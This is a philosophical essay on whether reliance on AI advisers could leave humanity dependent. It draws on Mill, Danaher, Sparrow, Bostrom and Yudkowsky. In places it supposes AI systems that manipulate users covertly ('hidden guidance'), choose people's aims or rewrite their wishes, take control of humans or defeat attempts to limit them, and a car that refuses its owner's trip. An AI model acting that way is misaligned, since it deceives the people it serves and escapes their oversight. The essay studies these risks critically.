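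| Voters who follow the adviser | Majority right when the adviser is wrong | Majority right overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 42% | 97.1% |
| 40 | 1% | 95.1% |
| 101 | 0% | 95.0% |

When people judge independently, their mistakes mostly cancel out. Followers all make the same mistake. If 40 people in a group of 101 are followers, the other 61 can almost never outvote that mistake, but if only 20 are, the others usually can. So the people who keep thinking for themselves protect everyone, including the followers. Yet each independent thinker would be right more often by deferring, which is Russell's commons problem.

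The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because real neighbours read the same newspapers and already share many mistakes. It also applies only to questions that people face together. If the 101 people each had a different rash, the adviser would leave fewer of them wrong, about five instead of 30. The town could do even better by consulting several advisers that made different mistakes.

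Today's models probably do not differ enough for this. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. A user who checks one chatbot against another may therefore get less of a second opinion than she thinks.

People's own work can also become more alike when they use AI. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better, but those stories were more alike. Neither study was about personal advice, so they don't show that people who consult the same models also choose more similar careers or want more similar lives.

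Convergence could also make it harder for people to form new aims together. Rousse mentions the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a form of mistreatment at work and organise against it. If each woman had instead asked a chatbot trained on what people had already written, it might have told her that she had a rude boss and drafted a tactful email to him. But a company with millions of users could notice such a pattern before any of them did, if it chose to look for it and tell them.

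### A guardian for the whole human race

Krook makes the most far-reaching claim about where this could lead. He compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. He imagines a benevolent AI that makes better decisions than any person could. People would have to choose between running their own lives badly and submitting to the AI. He expects them to submit more and more as it improves, until institutions resist human decisions altogether.

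His main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021. The example fits only part of his argument, because Spears went on touring and performing complicated shows throughout. She was a capable adult under domination and had not lost her skills by taking advice. Her case also differs because a court imposed the arrangement, whereas people ask for AI guidance and can ignore it.

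Guidance becomes guardianship only when somebody takes away people's option to refuse it. Krook includes this step in a story about a self-driving car that won't take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. A car maker or regulator would have to give the car that power, however well it judged the weather.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about escape. Spears had fans who campaigned for her and a judge she could address, and she eventually got out of her conservatorship. If all of humanity had the same guardian, there would be nobody outside the arrangement to appeal to.

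### Losing power without losing ability

Krook presents his paper as in line with the "gradual disempowerment" thesis, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in January 2025, but the two arguments differ more than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and are under less pressure to take their wishes into account. A general strike would put little pressure on a government that draws its revenue from automated industry. Elections might continue, but voters would have less bargaining power.

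Humanity can become dependent without anyone becoming less capable. Farmers replaced their horses with tractors even though the horses could pull ploughs as well as before. Dependent people can also keep a great deal of power. A nineteenth-century duke who couldn't dress without his valet might still own large estates and sit in the House of Lords.

The two problems therefore need different evidence and remedies. Proof that AI leaves people's judgement intact would not reassure Kulveit and colleagues, and teaching people to make better decisions would not restore their bargaining power. Each problem could still make the other worse, because people with poor judgement would defend their influence badly, and people whose decisions changed nothing would have less reason to practise making them.

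### Writing, calculators and navigation

Predictions that a tool will make people helpless have a poor record. Plato's Socrates was right that writing would weaken people's memories, since hardly anyone today could recite the *Iliad*. But writing let people do things no one could do from memory, such as keep the accounts of an empire or check a long proof line by line.

Calculators caused similar alarm. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside normal lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. This fits the idea that help does the most harm to people who are still learning the basics.

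An institution can revive a skill it has dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching most of its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and brought the subject back in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could disable GPS. The academy that trains officers for American merchant ships had never stopped teaching it, so some people still knew how to do it.

*Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) notes that people have always handed memory and calculation over to tools, and that this often reorganised mental work without reducing it. Someone who no longer spends her evenings comparing phone tariffs can spend them thinking about whether to change career. People also respond differently to new technology, and some refuse it. Amish communities in America, which are growing quickly, decide for themselves which machines to allow. As the vote about the bridge suggests, a minority like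 this can be useful to everyone else.

The comparison with these earlier tools is weakened by the fact that AI advisers cover nearly every subject. People with a calculator or a satnav could move their effort to other tasks, where the tool was no help. A general adviser can usually advise on those tasks too. Orwell made the same complaint about machines, that men freed from digging ditches might turn to carpentry only to find that machines could do that as well.

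AI guidance can also cover how far to rely on AI. A woman who suspects she consults a chatbot too often can ask it whether she does. It may well give her a sensible answer and tell her to decide a few things alone, but if she accepts this only because the chatbot said so, she has deferred to it again. *Position* adds that AI can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface. A reader in a library has to compare sources that disagree, and so gets some practice at judging them.

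She can, however, put the chatbot away for a week and see how she gets on, or ask her sister, who has watched her for years. These checks work as long as she has enough confidence to try them and her sister isn't asking the same chatbot. The danger is therefore greater than with earlier tools, but it comes more from people having no other source of guidance than from the quality of the advice.

### Whether people could recover

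"Irreversible" can mean that the people affected never recover, that recovery takes several generations, or that humanity never recovers. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve "existential" for outcomes from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and call a disaster "catastrophic" if people could eventually recover from it. Premise 4 requires only that the loss be hard to reverse, which is easier to establish than that it would be permanent.

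Whole societies have lost important abilities before. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece collapsed in about 1200 BC, their script, Linear B, disappeared with them, because only a small class of scribes had used it. The Greeks then did without writing for some 400 years, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. They recovered because they had neighbours who could write. If every country relied on the same few AI systems, there might be no neighbours who had kept the lost ability.

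A lasting loss would require that almost nobody anywhere could still direct their own lives, and that people no longer knew or cared that they couldn't. We are not close to this. Billions of adults learned to run their lives before chatbots existed, and they will be around to teach their children for decades. If the next generation never got the practice, the loss would become much harder to reverse once most of those adults had died.

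Russell finds some comfort in people's ability to switch off their machines, since children can't do the same to their parents. But people who depended on the machines for food would go hungry if they switched them off. His proposed remedy is a cultural movement towards "autonomy, agency, and ability", which he compares to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. Sparta took boys from their families at seven and supervised them for most of their youth, so it is an odd model for people who want to direct their own lives. Russell also suggests that superintelligent machines may have to help shape the solution, in which case people would rely on AI for advice on how to become less dependent on it. A less drastic approach, which requires no global programme, would be for schools and parents to leave some decisions for children to make unaided.

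Early warning would make recovery easier. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest tracking agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, so that people would notice a widespread decline. They fear that people with impaired judgement would mismanage the dangerous technologies they had inherited, including AI.

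Such measures need a baseline from before chatbots. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested adults' skills in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT came out. Compared with a decade earlier, literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere. Anyone who started measuring now could easily blame AI for a decline that began before chatbots.

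Literacy and working memory are also only part of self-direction. Researchers could test it more directly by giving a new group of 12-year-olds the same task every year, such as planning a day out on a fixed budget without any devices, and then showing them a flawed plan to see whether they notice the problem. With adults, they could study what happens when a popular chatbot goes down for an afternoon. It would be a bad sign if users put off more of their ordinary decisions with each outage. It would also be a bad sign if fewer people ever consulted anyone except an AI system, or if the life plans of people who had never met became more alike.

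AI researchers have paid little attention to such questions. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers, and psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere. *Brainrot* also suggests that the neglect will last, because these harms are hard to identify early. Unlike a slur, a decline in someone's ability to decide doesn't show up in a single reply.

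## What would be lost if the advice were good

Premise 5 of the infantilisation argument is that a dependent humanity would be a grave loss even if the advice were good. Altman seems to agree. To test the premise, we can imagine an adviser that gives good advice and never flatters anyone. People who follow it are healthier, have calmer marriages and owe less money than they would without it, and on reflection they are glad they followed it. Many people still feel that something is wrong, but they disagree about what it is, and some of their reasons get weaker as the adviser improves.

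### The risk that good advice turns bad

The most practical worry is that the advice may not stay good. A woman who has forgotten how to judge a pension plan can't tell when her adviser starts recommending bad ones.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar point about rulers in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a perfect despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity" who passes good laws and appoints honest officials while his subjects grow passive. Mill thought that in an advanced country such a ruler would do more harm than a bad despot, because he would sap people's energy more thoroughly. For example, he believed that two generations of mild rule under Augustus, the first Roman emperor, left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his harsher successor, Tiberius.

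If an adviser has a 1 per cent chance each year of going wrong in a way that only people with practised judgement would notice, the chance of this happening within 30 years is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). That is a good reason to keep people in practice, though not necessarily everyone. Independent testers, rival advisers and a minority who still decide for themselves could raise the alarm.

This reason also can't support premise 5 by itself. It is a reason to fear bad advice, so it would disappear if we were sure the advice would stay good. Anyone who would still object must have another reason.

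### Mill on choosing a plan of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that people use their powers of perception, judgement and moral preference only when they make a choice. Someone who picks her own plan of life has to observe, think ahead, gather information, decide, and then have the firmness to stick to what she decided. Mill grants that a person might be guided "in some good path" without doing any of this, but he asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

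Mill complained that his contemporaries followed custom, asking what people of their station usually did and never what would suit them. Part of his case is that customs fit individuals badly. He argues that a man can't get a coat that fits unless someone makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he doubts that it is easier to fit him with a life. This was a strong objection to Victorian custom, but it is a weak one to a personal AI adviser, which could tailor its advice to each user, and it becomes weaker as the adviser improves.

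Mill also argues that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. The evidence for this causal claim is much better for particular skills than for judgement in general. A person whose adviser chose her career and her house could also exercise her judgement elsewhere. Running a quarrelsome choir, for example, might still require all the powers Mill lists.

Mill's remaining argument would hold even if the advice were perfect. He writes that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is the best, "because it is his own mode". He supports this less with reasoning than with an example, in which machines in human form could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his day for these machines.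 The prayers are the most persuasive part of the example, because the point of praying is hardly to get the prayers said. If some parts of life are like prayer in this way, good results can't make up for a person not doing them himself.

Mill accepts that people can take advice, but he objects to their adopting an answer without the reasons for it. He says that custom has some claim to people's deference because it records what others have learned, and that the glory of the average man is that he can follow wiser people "with his eyes open". The woman with the job offer would still be using her judgement if she listened to an adviser's reasons and agreed with them.

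Mill's phrase "comparative worth" is harder to defend. The man with an intellectual disability who chooses a flat with a supporter's help isn't worth less than a man who chooses alone. Mill is more convincing if we take him to mean that it is better for a person to develop these powers as far as he can, and that a guardian who lets them weaken deprives him of something.

### Receiving a good life instead of making one

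In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, the philosopher John Danaher (2017) distinguishes moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can suffer or benefit but don't set and pursue moral goals of their own. Adults are both. Danaher doesn't expect them to stop being agents altogether, but he worries that their agency could weaken from disuse until they were mostly recipients of benefits.

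Danaher illustrates this with the film *Wall-E*, in which robots that seem to care about people carry them around a spaceship in motorised chairs and keep them supplied with junk food and entertainment. He accepts that people who lose their agency in one area may find more of it in another, so self-driving cars alone wouldn't worry him much. He also accepts that many people are miserable at work and that losing it could set them free. But he worries that machines are taking over work, government and private decisions together, which could leave people with no other area in which to exercise their agency.

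He describes a government official who refuses someone's welfare payments because an algorithm recommends it. If the official can't follow the reasoning or challenge the result, he is little more than a "rubber stamp". Something similar could happen at home. Suppose a husband's AI adviser tells him that he has hurt his wife, and when and how to apologise. He follows the advice, and the marriage improves. But his wife probably wanted him to notice for himself that he had hurt her, and he didn't. We would miss this loss if we counted only how well things turned out for him, because part of it falls on her.

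Danaher gives several reasons for valuing agency. Ancient Greek ethics defined the good life by traits such as courage and honesty, which people have to exercise for themselves. Liberal states justify people's rights partly by their capacity to run their own lives. Much moral progress has consisted of recognising slaves and women as agents. These reasons show how much our institutions assume that people exercise agency, and a government might respect people's liberty less if they stopped exercising it. They don't show that a contented passenger on the spaceship is worse off, unless one already accepts the values Danaher appeals to.

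Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher still has to show that AI will be friendly, or at least neutral, and that people will rely on it too much in their personal decisions. Both are fair demands of a forecast, but Premise 5 assumes they are met, because it concerns what would be bad about such a future if it came.

### A kind master

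In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, "they might decide to keep us as pets" if we were lucky. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we shouldn't call this luck. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which being free means that nobody dominates you. On this account, one party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

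1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can interfere as it pleases and nothing forces it to respect other people's interests as those people see them. A tax doesn't have to be domination, because citizens can challenge it in public or in court and vote out the government that imposed it. A benevolent dictator who raised the same tax would dominate them.

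All three conditions concern what the master could do, so neither his kindness nor the competence of the people he rules makes a difference. People could keep every skill they have, including the skill of spotting bad advice, and Sparrow would still call them unfree if a superintelligent AI could overrule them at will. A test of their abilities would not detect this loss. Pettit suggests testing instead whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that humans would fail this test and pander to the AI, much as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

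Mill made the same point about a good despot in 1861. The despot might permit a free press and local councils, but his subjects would know that they held their liberty "on sufferance" and were legally slaves, however indulgent their master.

Advice that a person can ignore doesn't meet Pettit's first condition, so guidance is not in itself domination. But Pettit counts manipulation as interference, and a company whose adviser reaches hundreds of millions of people could change what it recommends overnight. An AI agent with access to a woman's bank account could stop paying her rent. Here the domination comes from access and the lack of any check on the company, and better advice would not change that. People need ways to contest what the company does and alternatives they can switch to.

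An AI's capability matters more if it is superintelligent. Writers on superintelligence often assume that such a system could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, building one would give humanity a master, whatever its developers intended.

Sparrow argues that even if developers could guarantee that the system would never want to harm anyone, people would still be unfree, because it could harm them if it did want to. He admits that this case pushes ideas about liberty to their limits. The guarantee will probably satisfy readers who dislike domination mainly because masters can change their minds, but not those who object to having a master at all. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, though he says we should see this as a threat and not a promise.

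### The case for good guidance

People who reject premise 5 usually think that what matters is how well people's lives go for them, so they see better decisions as a clear gain. Doctors catch more tumours early, fewer families take out ruinous loans, and fewer people marry someone who will make them miserable. The satisfaction of having decided for oneself can seem minor compared with a child's leukaemia. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says of a future of this kind that getting rid of all the bad things in life might be reason enough to want it, even without adding any positive goods.

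Deciding can also be a burden. In 2009, Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar compared parents in the United States and France whose babies had died after hospitals withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, and they felt more guilt and doubt than the French parents, whose doctors had made it. Yet the Americans did not wish they had left it to the doctors, so defenders of guidance and defenders of self-direction can both draw on the study. Mill's principles also leave room for both views, since he says that a way of life which keeps one person's faculties in good order can be a "distracting burthen" to another.

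Good free advice would most help people who can't afford advice now. Rich people already have accountants, lawyers, private doctors and assistants who manage their diaries, and few people call them infantilised. A woman on a low wage who gets a threatening letter about an old debt may have nobody to ask. If an AI adviser tells her that the debt is too old for a court to enforce, she is less at the mercy of others. It would be insulting to tell her that she would have grown by working it out alone.

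Praise of struggle often comes from people who have been able to choose their struggles. Orwell, who thought effort kept people from going soft, went to Wigan for research and could leave when he had finished. The philosopher Sasha Mudd, writing in Prospect, values hard-earned learning apart from its results and calls it "both humbling and ennobling". A cleaner with two jobs may feel that she has already had enough hardship. Bostrom mentions that medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockayne, where people feasted and rested all day.

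But people in hardship also care about running their own lives. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1855 of the enslaved man: "give him a good master, and he wishes to become his own master". Slavery was incomparably worse than anything an AI adviser does, but Douglass's remark counts against the idea that people want to direct their own lives only when others treat them badly.

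A person may reasonably choose guidance. If a man of eighty hands his investments to an adviser so that he can spend his mornings painting, he has made a good decision about how to use his time. Overruling him to protect his autonomy would also be paternalistic.

How much all this weakens premise 5 depends on what welfare is. If it is only pleasure, a perfectly guided life lacks nothing. If it is getting what one wants, only people who want to direct their own lives lose something. If Mill is right that self-direction is itself part of well-being, everyone loses something, but the gains in health and peace of mind might still outweigh the loss.

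### Two equally happy lives

In one thought experiment, two women, Marta and Elena, are equally happy throughout their lives. Each becomes a vet in the same small town, marries, raises two children, loses her father early and dies at 84, grateful for her life. Marta makes her own major decisions, sometimes after months of doubt, while Elena takes each of hers to a perfect adviser and does what it recommends. Many people would say that Marta has the better life.

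That reaction could have several causes, so it helps to change one feature of Elena's life at a time.

| Version | Does Elena know about the guidance? | Can she stop it? | Who chose her aims? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open guidance | Yes | Yes | Elena |
| Hidden guidance | No | Yes | Elena |
| Locked guidance | Yes | No | Elena |
| Chosen aims | Yes | Yes | The adviser |

Elena wants to work with animals and live near the sea. With open guidance, the adviser tells her which college to attend and which town to live in. It is hard to see much wrong with this. She is like a patient with an excellent doctor. She may have missed some practice at making such choices, or some pride in making them, but she may also have had more time for her children.

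With hidden guidance, the adviser arranges events in Elena's life. It leaves a college leaflet where she will find it and seats her next to her future husband on a train. It would stop if she said she wanted to be free of such help, but the question never occurs to her. Her days feel exactly like Marta's, yet this version seems much worse, even if she never finds out. *Free to Optimize*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), gives a reason. People have preferences about the world as well as about their feelings, and one of these is to "really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". Hidden guidance leaves this preference unmet, although Elena believes it is met.

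With locked guidance, Elena knows everything, but the adviser controls her bank account and her lease, and she can't dismiss it, though she never wants to. John Locke described a similar case in the seventeenth century. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks it, and when the man wakes, he likes the company so much that he stays gladly. Locke thought the man stayed voluntarily even though he wasn't free to go. Much of the unease about Elena comes from the thought that she or the adviser might change. Some of it fades if we stipulate that neither ever will, though Sparrow would say that none of it should. The power to leave seems to matter largely as protection, which real people need because real advisers do change.

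In the last version, Elena has no idea at seventeen what she wants. The adviser recommends veterinary science because it predicts that she will come to love it, and she does. This troubles many people, though Marta's aims had outside causes too. Perhaps she became a vet because the only good science teacher at her school kept sheep. But nobody arranged that to turn her into a particular kind of woman, whereas Elena's adviser compared the people she might become and picked one. Like the man whose AI system chose his wife, Elena may feel differently about the result once she learns the reason for the choice, for instance if it was that the town was short of vets.

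Marta may be less self-directed than she looks, too. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that foresees that a man will earn $999,750 by his own work. To make sure he has at least a million, it gives him just $250. If he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to the total. An AI that gave him a flat million and then left him alone would have been far more generous and would have controlled him less, because every dollar he earned would have added to his total. If some guardian had been ready to give Marta a happy life whatever she chose, her months of doubt would have decided very little. Elena, with open guidance and real alternatives, would then have had more control over her life than Marta.

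The adviser is equally accurate in every version, so its accuracy is not what makes the guided life disturbing. People mind most when it deceives Elena, chooses her aims or makes her choices pointless. Developers could build a highly capable adviser that did none of these things.

Intuitions like these are not strong evidence, because people tend to favour the kind of life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their life so far had been a computer simulation. Nearly half said they would rather stay in it than wake up to an unknown reality. Similarly, someone who learned that she had been living like Elena all along might not switch the adviser off.

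How Marta's life goes also matters. If she chooses a husband who drinks and has ten wretched years, Elena's life starts to look better to most people, at least if Elena's guidance is open. Self-direction seems to be worth something even when it brings no extra happiness, but few people would give up everything else for it. The term "grave loss" in premise 5 seems right for a humanity that AI systems deceive or trap, or whose aims they choose, but too strong for one that takes excellent advice on how to achieve its own aims and could stop taking it.

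### When nobody needs to do anything

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where AI does everything so well that human effort has no practical purpose. He compares the need to earn money or brush one's teeth to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He wonders whether people would keep any shape if every such need went away, or turn into contented blobs.

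According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, which people could survive with a good culture of leisure. In deep redundancy, even working to improve oneself is pointless as a means to anything, because tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept and an AI could edit a new language into their brains.

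Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks people are too quick to sneer at pleasure, and that they could combine it with understanding and beauty. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball in the hole using a club, so she gains nothing if a machine drops it in for her. Other people can supply more natural purposes. If a friend asks someone to speak at her wedding, she wants that person's own words, and a better speech from an AI would let her down. Bostrom suspects that there are many "quiet values" of this sort, such as honouring one's ancestors, which people now overlook because they have more urgent needs.

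These examples help explain what self-direction could be for when nobody needs its results. Some aims require that the person pursue them herself, so no adviser, however capable, can make her redundant. But it isn't clear that such aims could fill a life. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2024), finds one of the proposals a little gimmicky. One person arranges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a real reason to climb. He also doubts that sport would last, because there would be little point in holding a lifting contest if a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much he would ever lift.

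Alexander prefers the idea of setting aside zones where no help is available, which Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. He asks what should happen if she lies at the bottom shouting that she has changed her mind. This is the gambler's problem with the bank transfers, but with her life at stake. A safe word agreed beforehand would allow her to be rescued, but it would also remove some of the danger she came for.

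Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never weighs these goods against each other. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't say how much of one is worth how much of the other. He also argues that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life, even for someone who can't add to it. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and on his theory people in a solved world would fall short.

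Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, is less easily satisfied than Bostrom. He discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels where benevolent superintelligent Minds run everything and humans live in perfect health for about 400 years, getting what they want by asking a Mind for it. Yudkowsky objects that the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. He compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who are supposed to defeat the White Witch but are just there while the lion Aslan does it. He doesn't think it would help to give people "cute little roles" that a Mind could do better. He would rather keep such Minds out of people's affairs and let humans become more capable at their own pace.

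*Free to Optimize* asks what kind of help would leave people something to do. Help can be so thorough that the outcome no longer depends on their choices, or so reliable that they stop trying. *Free to Optimize* suggests giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to learn and use. Engineers, for example, learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes that fly, rather than praying for gravity to spare the aeroplane.

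A government that bans hidden fees on loans gives this kind of help, because borrowers can then compare offers and choose. An adviser that steers each borrower to the best loan would get better results, but the outcome would depend less on the borrower's own choices. Under Yudkowsky's approach, some people would still choose badly and suffer for it. He offers it only as a minimum that any better idea would have to beat, and it seems wrong for emergencies, such as when the father of a child with a high fever needs to be told the diagnosis.

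Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree about whether a purpose still counts if someone arranged it. A golfer doesn't mind that somebody invented golf, but she might well mind learning that an AI had founded her club and recruited her friends to keep her occupied. She would be in much the same position as Elena on the train.

Both also leave people to decide what to want. A machine that supplies every means doesn't answer that question, so this part of self-direction could outlast all the others. It would also be vulnerable in a new way, because technology in Bostrom's solved world can reshape human nature itself. An AI system that could grant any wish could also change what people wish for, and if developers had built it to make people content, changing their wishes might be easier than granting them.
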